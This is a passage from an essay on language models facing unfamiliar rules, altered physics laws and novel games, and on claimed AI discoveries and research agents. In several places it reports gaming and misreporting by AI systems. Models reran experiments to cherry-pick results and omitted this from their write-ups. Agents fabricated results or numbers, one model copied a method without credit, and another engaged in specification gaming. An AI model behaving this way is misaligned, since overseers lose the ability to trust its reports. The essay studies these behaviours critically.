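
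### Rules that the solver can rewrite

In the puzzle game Baba Is You, the rules are spelled out in word blocks that the player can push. Suppose Baba, a small animal, is in a closed room and a flag is outside it. The blocks spell BABA IS YOU, so the player controls Baba, and FLAG IS WIN, so reaching the flag wins. A third line, inside the room, spells WALL IS STOP, so Baba cannot walk through the walls. If Baba pushes the word STOP out of line, the third rule no longer holds and Baba can walk through the wall to the flag.

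This only partly fits Boden's description of transformation, because pushing a block is an ordinary move and the rule that words in a line take effect never changes. A program that tries enough moves will eventually break up WALL IS STOP by accident. The game therefore tests whether a solver explores a space that includes the game's own rules.

Early results were poor. In 2024, Cloos and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two Gemini 1.5 models on simplified levels, and the models did very badly when they had to change or combine rules. In 2025, van Wetten and colleagues tried fine-tuning, but it didn't significantly improve models' solutions.

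In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on three sets of levels. The rules in the first set agree with common sense, as in WALL IS STOP. Those in the second conflict with it, as in LAVA IS SAFE or WALL IS YOU. Those in the third change during play, so a player might need to make walls passable to escape, then solid again to block a pursuer. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

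| Solver | Ordinary rules | Conflicting rules | Rules that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, choosing moves | 62.2 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing a program to solve the level | 71.1 | 31.1 | 28.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, choosing moves | 57.8 | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing a program to solve the level | 68.9 | 31.1 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o with a search program | 62.2 | 53.3 | 52.0 |
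| Fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B with a search program | 93.3 | 75.6 | 62.0 |
| People, after a tutorial video | 95.6 | 82.2 | 78.0 |

Conflicting rules lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 49 points when it chose moves, and lowered people's scores by 13. Each of the first two sets has only 45 levels, but that difference is too large to be due to chance.

GPT-4o, a much older model, did far better than Gemini 3 Pro on the two harder sets because it only had to write a program describing what each move does under the current rules. A conventional search program then looked for a winning sequence. GPT-4o scored 13.3% on conflicting levels when it had only one try at the description, and 53.3% when it could test and correct it. Getting the stated rules right was evidently a large part of the difficulty. The fine-tuned Qwen model divided the work in a similar way, after training on about 600 examples that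 paired identical maps with contradictory rules. It had the best scores of any model, but it had practised on levels of the same kind.

Xu and colleagues also argue that larger models are more biased towards familiar meanings. They compared the probabilities a model gave to a move that follows the stated rule and one that follows common sense. When the rules were described in ordinary language, Llama 3 70B favoured common sense by 0.18, a stronger bias than its smaller version had. When the same rules were written as code, it favoured the stated rule by 0.29. The solved levels don't support the argument about size, though. Qwen 2.5 72B solved more conflicting levels than its 7B version under every method. When the models had to write programs, it solved 53.3% of these levels, while Gemini 3 Pro, a far stronger model in general, solved 31.1%. Something about the programs must have affected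 these scores, not just the models' grasp of the rules.

### Games that nobody has played before

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tests models on new, automatically generated card games, because a known game with changed rules still resembles the original. A program assembles two-player betting games from parts such as auctions, side bets and chances to look at an opponent's card. The model receives the complete rulebook and then plays.

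One game uses eight cards (the 10, jack, queen and king of two suits), and each player starts with three. Between two rounds of betting, a player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. If one particular player holds a king, a card swap becomes available. A hand's final score is the sum of its ranks, plus three points for a pair of jacks and minus three for each king. Poker experience helps with the betting, but a player who always treats kings as good cards will misjudge some hands.

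Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 such games. GPT-6 Astra came first, at an estimated 0.72 chips per game above the average model. The order of the next three is uncertain because their estimates were close. Llama 3.3 70B came last, at 2.56 chips per game below the average.

No people took part, so the researchers used perfect play as the standard. For 27 of the games, they calculated an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The five leading models broke even against it, averaging −0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. In 99.1% of the decisions that the researchers could score, GPT-6 Astra chose a move that did not lower its expected result. The best models can evidently apply a long list of unfamiliar rules almost without error, at least in short games. It is less clear how well they play the hardest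 games, since most of those were too large to solve exactly and the differences between models were widest there.

Julian Togelius, who studies AI in games, and his colleagues argue that unseen games are a much better test of general ability than famous ones. Programs that beat champions at chess, Go or video games train on one game for an enormous number of rounds, and their skill doesn't carry over to a new game. GENSTRAT supports this choice of test but weakens the case for pessimism about AI playing new games, because the same general-purpose models played dozens of them well without training on any. Its games are easier than new video games in other respects. They are written entirely in words, come with full instructions and usually last only a few moves, while a player in a new video game has to work out from the screen what the objects do, often over thousands of steps.

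ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid games from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives no instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trying things. When the foundation released the games in March 2026, people could complete all of them, but the leading models scored below 1%. The scoring compares how many actions models and people need, so a model that wins by long trial and error gets little credit. The figure also predates stronger models. Still, the contrast with GENSTRAT is so large that the missing instructions, visual layout and demand for efficiency probably all contribute.

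### Altered laws of nature

Discovering a hidden rule is closer to what scientists do. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, took 12 laws of physics and made 108 altered versions, for example by changing an exponent. Newton's law of gravity might become

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r³,

with the cube of the distance r where the real law has the square. A model doesn't see the formula. It chooses masses and a distance, and the simulation returns the force. If it measures a force of 8 and then doubles the distance, Newton's law predicts 2, but the simulation returns 1. One more measurement at three times the original distance, where the new law gives about 0.30, would help confirm the cube.

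In harder versions, the law is one part of a larger system. The model receives only the system's final output and must infer the law from it, using other equations given in the prompt. An answer counts as correct if the formula has the right form, whatever the values of its constants. The table shows accuracy over all 324 tasks, first without and then with the ability to run Python code.

| Model | Without code | With code |
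|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.1% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 18.9% |

GPT-5 had little trouble with the unfamiliarity of the laws. When it could measure a law directly, it found 90.3% of the slightly altered laws and 87.5% of the heavily altered ones. When the law was part of a complex system, it found 72.9% and 40.3%. Memory of the real law would have hurt in both settings, so most of the difficulty came from separating the law from the rest of the system. The change in the law mattered more for weaker models. Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro could measure the law directly, its score fell from 96.5% on slightly altered laws to 69.4% on heavily altered ones, although the heavily altered formulas are also more complicated.

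Surprisingly, code lowered the scores of the stronger models. The effect is clear for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lost almost ten points, but GPT-5's loss of 2.6 points is just under twice its standard error and could be partly chance. Zheng and colleagues suggest that weak models use code for arithmetic they need help with, while strong models use it to fit a formula to the data and stop when the fit is good enough. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could run code just once, phrases such as "what if" became rarer in its reasoning relative to words such as "verify". The researchers say this fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

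*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, late 2026) reports scores for smaller models, each working in a simple loop of reasoning and experiments: 66.5% for Muse-Glimmer-30B, 46.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 37.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. None is its developer's strongest model, so the scores don't show how much the strongest models have improved since GPT-5.

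*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a related test that gives models less help. Models plan experiments on moving particles, then explain the physics in words and write a program that reproduces it. The best of eleven leading models passed only half of the simulated worlds. The models consistently failed when they had to infer something hidden from the particles' motion.

### Mathematics that needs an unusual method

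Some problems have familiar rules but can't be solved by the familiar method. Suppose someone removes two opposite corners of a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62. Trying out placements doesn't answer the question. The solution is to count the squares of each colour. Every domino covers one black and one white square, but opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and the dominoes can't cover them all.

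In 2025, Sun and colleagues built OMEGA, a mathematics test based on categories adapted from Boden's. Its exploratory problems apply a known method to harder cases, its compositional problems require combining several known methods, and its transformative problems look familiar but need a different approach. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models on each type of problem. The models improved notably on the exploratory problems, only a little on the compositional ones and hardly at all on the transformative ones.

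This is roughly as expected, since a model that never tries colouring the board is never rewarded for it. However, the result comes from small models and narrow training, so it doesn't establish a limit on what larger models can find.

OMEGA also found that leading models of early 2025, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, became much less accurate as problems grew more complex. The best systems have since solved open research problems far harder than OMEGA's questions, so those scores are no longer a useful guide to what the best systems can do.

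"Transformative" may also be too strong a word for such problems. The domino argument is famous, and a model trained on most published mathematics will have many colouring proofs in its training data. Applying colouring to a new problem would be a combination in Boden's sense. The method is unusual only for that problem, and broad training helps a model find it.

### Ideas, rules and exploration

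A model could fail these tests because it has no good ideas, because it misapplies rules it has read, or because it explores badly. A shortage of unusual ideas seems the least likely explanation. In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to imagine animals from another planet and found that most of their creatures closely resembled those on Earth. *AlienBench* (2026) gives models the same task and scores ten features by whether they depart from this pattern. All ten models scored higher than 100 people given the same prompt. Unusual ideas are much easier to produce than useful ones, though, and the models that invented tricks for altered riddles had many ideas that didn't help.

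The esoteric languages allow a more direct test. Sharma and colleagues told three weaker agents about the strategy of writing generators, and separately gave them a small library of working code for building them. The library contained no solutions to the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems each agent solved.

| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and code library |
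|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The advice wasn't enough for these agents, which suggests that they lacked more than the idea. Two of them could use the strategy once someone had built the difficult parts, but the third still couldn't. More test runs didn't help Haiku 4.5 either, whereas Opus 4.6 solved more problems with them.

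Misapplied rules best explain much of the failure on Baba Is You. The models had access to the rules, and the older GPT-4o did much better once it could check its description of the rules. The leading models played almost perfectly in GENSTRAT, which suggests that they now rarely misapply rules in short games with clear rulebooks.

When the rules are hidden, models are weakest at learning from evidence. Yu and colleagues classified errors in 243 NewtonBench runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In 25.1% of the runs, the model made claims that its own data didn't support. In 16.9% it considered too narrow a range of explanations, and in 15.7% it kept a hypothesis after identifying evidence against it. On a chemistry test, the most common error was considering too narrow a range of explanations. The mix of errors evidently depends on the subject and may differ for stronger models.

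Attempts to correct these weaknesses had mixed results. Having Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite propose four explanations at a time and choose one raised its NewtonBench score by 3.3 points, while making it run tests designed to refute its explanation raised it by 7.1. Neither method helped Muse-Glimmer-30B much. Yu and colleagues' own system, which records every explanation and the evidence for and against it, raised all three models' scores by 5.6 to 15.3 points. It cut the share of Flash-Lite's runs with stubborn beliefs from 15.7% to 9.5%, but the share with narrow exploration fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%. Helping a model drop a bad explanation seems easier than helping it think of the right one.

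### Small rule changes as a forecast

If robustness to small changes were a sign of creative ability, models that handle renaming well should also do well on the tests described here. Four models have results on both NewtonBench and the 360 planning tasks of Corrêa and colleagues.

| Model | Planning, ordinary names | Planning, random names | Relative drop | NewtonBench, without code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
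| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 5.8% |

The four models rank in the same order on renamed tasks solved as on NewtonBench, but they also rank in that order on ordinary tasks solved. The relative drop from ordinary to renamed tasks matches the NewtonBench order slightly less well, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest drop but GPT-5 found more laws. Four models are far too few for a firm conclusion, but these results give no sign that a small drop predicts discovery better than general ability does.

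A model whose planning score drops only slightly when names change can still do poorly under unfamiliar rules. Gemini 3 Pro lost only 13% of its planning score when the names changed, but it solved just six of the 45 Baba Is You levels with conflicting rules when it played by choosing moves. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%, but without tools it solved at most 7.5% of the problems in any esoteric language. Scores on ordinary programming tasks predict performance under unfamiliar rules even less well. The six coding agents in the follow-up to EsoLang-Bench scored within 6.6 points of one another on SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used test of repairing real software, but their scores on the esoteric languages differed by as much as 88 points.

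Performance under one set of new rules predicts performance under another much better. Shadarevian and colleagues built six further games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. Across ten models, rankings in the betting games correlated at 0.95 with pooled results from these six. The correlation was still 0.90 after they adjusted for each model's position on a general leaderboard, although with so few models the true figure could be as low as 0.34. In all of these games, however, the models could read the rules before they played.

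## What real discoveries show about inventive uses of language models

In every test so far, somebody already knew the rules or the answer, which isn't true of a discovery. By late 2026, models had settled several famous mathematical problems, even though models can stumble when two operators swap meanings. But agents working on ordinary research questions were still producing papers that experts rejected.

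### The argument that models cannot invent

Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher who did early work on language models, made the sceptical argument on a podcast in March 2026. *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* collects extracts from the podcast. He accepts that models are good at combining remembered ideas, and thinks Boden might be surprised at how much this can achieve when the material is nearly everything people have written. But he denies that they can work well outside that material.

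Howard's analogy is a curve fitted to data. For example, the formula x − x³/6 closely matches the sine wave near zero. At x = 1 it gives 0.833, where the true value is 0.841, but at x = 6 it gives −30, where the true value is about −0.28. The close match near zero is no indication that the formula fails further out. Howard reports that several times a day in his own research, a model similarly goes from very clever to "worse than stupid".

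He also gives an example of apparent invention. Anthropic had Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, in Rust and without access to any existing compiler's code. But Claude's training data contained many copies of LLVM, the compiler toolkit that Chris Lattner created. Lattner told Howard that Claude's compiler repeated an LLVM design choice that no other compiler shares and that Lattner now considers a mistake. Howard calls the result a change of style.

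The argument becomes quite strong when combined with the experiments on altered tasks. A model with general methods should cope with a small change of rules, but many models don't. Invention departs further from the familiar than swapping an operator does, so a model that fails at the swap should fail at invention too. Howard complains that when he wants a new software design, models give him one that looks similar on the surface to the thing he is trying to get away from, which is the same mistake as answering an altered riddle with the famous answer.

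### Recombination and the missing border

The most common reply in the forum discussion is that inventions are rarely far from what people already know. One participant imagines a problem whose solution needs five ideas. When only three of them exist, somebody has to invent the other two and see how all five fit together. Once four exist, the task is much easier, and once the fifth appears, several groups may solve the problem at about the same time. On this view, people, like language models, do badly on problems far from what they know, and they reach unfamiliar ideas by small steps.

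Another participant questions whether the border exists. If the training distribution includes everything that recombination can produce, it is hard to say what lies outside it. Blaming a failure on the border explains nothing unless someone could have predicted the failure. Tasks also differ in many ways. If a task has 100 independent features, each with a 99% chance of falling in the familiar range, there is a 63% chance that at least one falls outside it, so most tasks would be partly unfamiliar.

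The same participant suggests that models fail mainly because they lack context, such as what a project needs and which approaches have already failed. Unlike Howard's account, this one implies that the same model should do much better with more information and no further training. GPT-4's addition in base nine is consistent with this, since it became much more accurate when the prompt included worked examples. But supplying context can be most of the work in research, and the participant finds models bad at gathering it on their own.

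These replies are stronger against the word "cannot" than against the practical complaint. Another participant points out that a weakness can be real even if people describe it vaguely. Old knowledge may transfer to a new problem only indirectly, as in Baba Is You, and a solver who transfers it carelessly will fail.

### An algorithm that experts thought impossible

The best-documented discovery concerns the speed of algorithms. In the 3SUM problem, a program receives n numbers and decides whether any three add up to zero. In all-pairs shortest paths, it receives a map with n junctions and finds the shortest route between every pair. The textbook methods take roughly n² steps for the first problem and n³ for the second. Decades of work had produced only slight improvements, and researchers widely assumed that nobody could lower the exponents. They used this assumption as evidence that many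 other problems were hard too.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both assumptions with an algorithm that Claude discovered. It lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a million numbers, the 3SUM improvement would save only about 1% of the steps, and enormous constant factors may make the algorithm impractical in its present form. The result matters because it shows that the old exponents were not a limit.

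Most of the algorithm's parts were already known. It multiplies two grids of numbers, one with N rows and D columns and the other with D rows and N columns. The product has N² entries, but the problem needs at most N²/√D of them. Calculating those one at a time takes about N²√D steps, because each involves D multiplications. Calculating the whole product takes at least N² steps, even with a very efficient method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982.

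Coppersmith's method uses an algebraic identity found by Arnold Schönhage to divide the multiplication into smaller and smaller ones, like a branching tree. Claude's algorithm follows only the branches that lead to a wanted entry. Each entry depends on many branches, but Schönhage's identity makes many entries share the same ones, so the algorithm can skip much of the tree. It takes about N²/D^0.063 steps. If D is 16 and one ignores constant factors, that is about 0.84N² steps, compared with 4N² for calculating the entries one at a time.

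Researchers had already proved that a fast method for this kind of matrix problem would give fast methods for 3SUM and shortest paths. They offered this as evidence that the matrix problem was hard, but it also meant that one new algorithm could speed up all the connected problems.

In Boden's terms this is a combination, the kind of work Howard expects models to do well, but it still counts against his broader conclusion. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who specialise in such algorithms, had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Researchers had also come to regard the matrix problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field, so the familiar answer was that no such algorithm existed. If recombination can overturn an answer like that, we learn little about how inventive a model can be by calling its work recombination.

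The model found this fast algorithm while working on a different task, in a session of 16 million output tokens without human input. An Anthropic employee was using the internal research model to investigate open problems in cryptography, and had told it to verify and improve some constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended the result. Anthropic later used a model to certify the main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

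### Other proofs, and who supplied the ideas

In December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. A rotation of ordinary space moves most points but maps its axis onto itself, so mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace. Bounded linear operators generalise rotating and stretching, and a separable complex Hilbert space is, in this problem, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space. The problem asks whether every such operator on that space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude showed that the answer is no by constructing an operator without one.

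*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The general strategy had a precedent in the counterexamples that Per Enflo and Charles Read published for other kinds of space in the 1980s. The new part was a construction that works in a Hilbert space, whose more regular geometry rules out many possibilities.

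People had a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes can differ from a smooth formula. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof in November 2026 after working on it with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays his account. According to Alpöge, he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore weaker evidence than the 3SUM result is that a model can choose a fruitful approach by itself.

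It also shows that a checker can verify a proof too long for anyone to read. The original proof had 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. A version of 76,000 lines followed within a week.

A dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows that a checker can't settle where a proof's method came from. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by about 10,000 agents in 88 hours, that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

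The proof is correct whoever is right about where the method came from. But if somebody pointed the agents towards it, the proof is mainly evidence of how well they can carry out a difficult plan. If they found the method themselves, they also did the inventive part.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a smaller engineering result, in which an AI system optimised a piece of code used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The new code improved on the best human versions by more than 15%, but the engineers who set the task judged its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". By contrast, Muon, a training method that cut the time for a standard exercise from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, came from original research by people.

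### Research without a proof to check

Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether language models could invent a useful training method on their own. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to improve on a strong baseline. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

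GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% once the researchers accounted for its slower training. The model seems to have arrived at it by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than this by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. If chance gives scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will beat its true average by about 1.5 points. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left out its own reruns.

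Lack of ideas was part of the problem, but a model can also fail at research when it already knows a good answer. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by copying part of the method without acknowledgment. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments had negative results.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions with no single score to improve. The questions were central to two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when data have changed. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use, and asked original authors to review the agents' papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

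The two agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the human researchers' own. But they rejected the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, based on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found that when an AI reviewer objected to the basic design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but didn't rethink the design.

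Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But a run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all the same failures, and both reviewers were confident in their verdicts.

A larger trial had a similar outcome. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists from fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing to propose follow-ups to their own papers and to list the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each attempted 15 follow-ups. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

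The agents knew the conditions in advance, so hidden requirements can't explain the failures. The standard was severe because a paper failed if it missed a single condition. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each of 30 independent conditions would meet them all only 21% of the time. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, one of the models under test. It had the best integrity record, passing on 11 of 15 papers, so the judge may have favoured its own work. Still, none of its papers met the full standard.

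Newer models have improved on routine office work but still fall short of a professional standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored models on Epoch's own tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees. These results may soon be out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

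### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Research ideas can also look better than they are until somebody carries them out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had specialists in language processing review ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the experts' averaged 4.84. The reviewers found the model's ideas slightly less feasible.

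In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues randomly assigned ideas from the model and from human experts to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying out one idea and then wrote a short paper on it. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, expected effectiveness and overall quality. The model's original lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

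The design is unusually informative because people ran the experiments in both groups, so the models' weaknesses at that work can't explain the fall. Reviewers have to guess whether a proposal will work, and a fluent description of an unusual method may make them too optimistic. But the ideas came from a 2024 model, and newer models may choose better ones. *Into the Unknown* doesn't show whether they do, because scientists supplied its research directions.

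The 2024 study also found that the model repeated itself. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated on a topic were distinct.

### How a checker changes the odds

A model can produce major discoveries and still be unreliable at research, because the two depend on different probabilities. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a checker can recognise a solution. For 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success (pass@k) is

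1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98.

Now suppose a project has 200 steps, the model gets each one right 98% of the time, and nobody can detect a mistake. The project succeeds only if every step is right, as with pass^k, and the chance of that is

0.98^200 ≈ 0.02.

A model that nearly always fails can still be almost certain to make a discovery if it has enough attempts, since only one needs to succeed. Small rule changes matter much less in this kind of search, as long as some chance of success remains, than in a long project where every step must be right. In such a project they raise the chance of an error at every step, and even a model that is nearly always right can be almost certain to make a mistake that spoils the result.

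A mathematical proof also needs every step to be right, but a checker such as Lean rejects a bad step at once, so the model can try again. If the model gets a second independent attempt at each of the 200 steps, the chance of an error at each step falls from 2% to 0.04%, and the chance of completing the proof rises from 2% to 92%.

The checker has to be very reliable, because wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. At a 2% success rate, about 4 of 200 attempts are right and 196 are wrong. The table assumes that the checker accepts every right answer.

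| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Expected number of wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 2 | 67% |
| 10% | 20 | 17% |
| 100% (no checking) | 196 | 2% |

One of the reviewing tools that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents recommended acceptance for papers that human experts rejected, and both agents cited its favourable verdict in their final reports. The researchers' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, but because both papers were bad, the study can't show whether it would have recognised a good one.

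A score checks only part of what people want from a solution. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, models tried to reduce the time needed to train a network to classify small pictures with 94% accuracy. As the title indicates, Fable 5 set a new record but also engaged in specification gaming, which means satisfying a measure in a way its designers did not intend. A proof checker is harder to fool, but people still have to make sure the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove.

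A checker isn't always enough, either. Both models failed the Epoch AI test even though it had a clear measure of success. Each experiment used up part of a limited budget, and the measure was noisy enough to reward repetition. Repeated attempts also help less when they share the same mistake. Suppose a model has a 4% chance per attempt on half of its problems and no chance on the other half, so its average success rate is 2%. After 200 attempts at each problem, it will have solved about 50% of them, compared with about 98% if it had a 2% chance on every problem. The repetitive research ideas suggest that real attempts often overlap in this way.

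### What announcements of success leave out

Published discoveries rarely come with a list of failed attempts. The 3SUM paper describes one successful session in an investigation of several open problems, but gives no count of the others. The count doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it is needed to estimate how often the model succeeds. One success would suggest a high rate if the model had tried two problems and a low rate if it had tried a thousand.

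One verified example is enough to refute the claim that models can never find an important new algorithm, even if failures go unreported. But no number of selected successes can show how likely a model is to succeed on the next problem, what an average success costs, or whether people did most of the work of choosing problems that were ready to be solved.

Without a checker, selective reporting can also make an AI system look successful. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and report only the acceptances. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 gets in. Conference reviewing is noisy enough to make this a real concern. In experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, two committees reviewed the same papers, and the results suggested that a second round of review would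 have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Sceptics can also be selective about evidence. A user who remembers a model saying something absurd may blame the unfamiliarity of the task, without counting the unfamiliar tasks that went well. The trials by Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues are valuable partly because they report every main attempt. However, they cover few kinds of research, and most of the models they tested were out of date by December 2026.

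### Using models when the rules are new

The measured weaknesses suggest that someone designing a new notation should avoid giving a familiar word or symbol a conflicting meaning. DeepSeek V4 Flash made far more errors with redefined common words than with invented ones, and in the renamed games, dictionary words hurt performance more than random strings did. An invented name is a better choice, as is a familiar one whose usual meaning fits. Invented symbols can still confuse weaker models, so it is worth testing the notation on a few easy cases first.

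When a rule has changed, the prompt should say so plainly and give examples. A note saying that the problems contained no typos only partly restored Qwen3-32B's score on altered competition problems, while worked examples helped GPT-4 much more with sums in base nine. Naming the familiar task that the new one resembles and explaining the difference may also help. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models sometimes mistook a new game for a familiar one.

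If the rules are precise enough, the model can write a program that applies them, and the user can test that program before relying on its answers. On Baba Is You levels with conflicting rules, GPT-4o did far better once it could test and correct its description of the rules. Code is less helpful when it leads a model to settle on an answer too early, as may have happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash on NewtonBench.

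Long tasks also need checks along the way. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, assistant agents misreported or invented results five times. The main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught the error each time, so none reached the final papers. Checking only whether a stage produced the correct result is not enough. ARC Prize describes models that completed a level of a game without learning how the game worked, and then could not build on that success. Asking the model for the current state of the game and the rule behind each move would expose this sooner than waiting for the final answer.

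Unverified claims of novelty deserve the most suspicion. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 both presented methods as new that had little effect, relied on earlier work, or both. A user can search the literature for the same method under another name, ask how many variants the model tried, and rerun the final version from scratch. Untested ideas need a small trial before anyone spends months on them, because the model-written proposals that experts rated most novel lost their lead once people carried them out.
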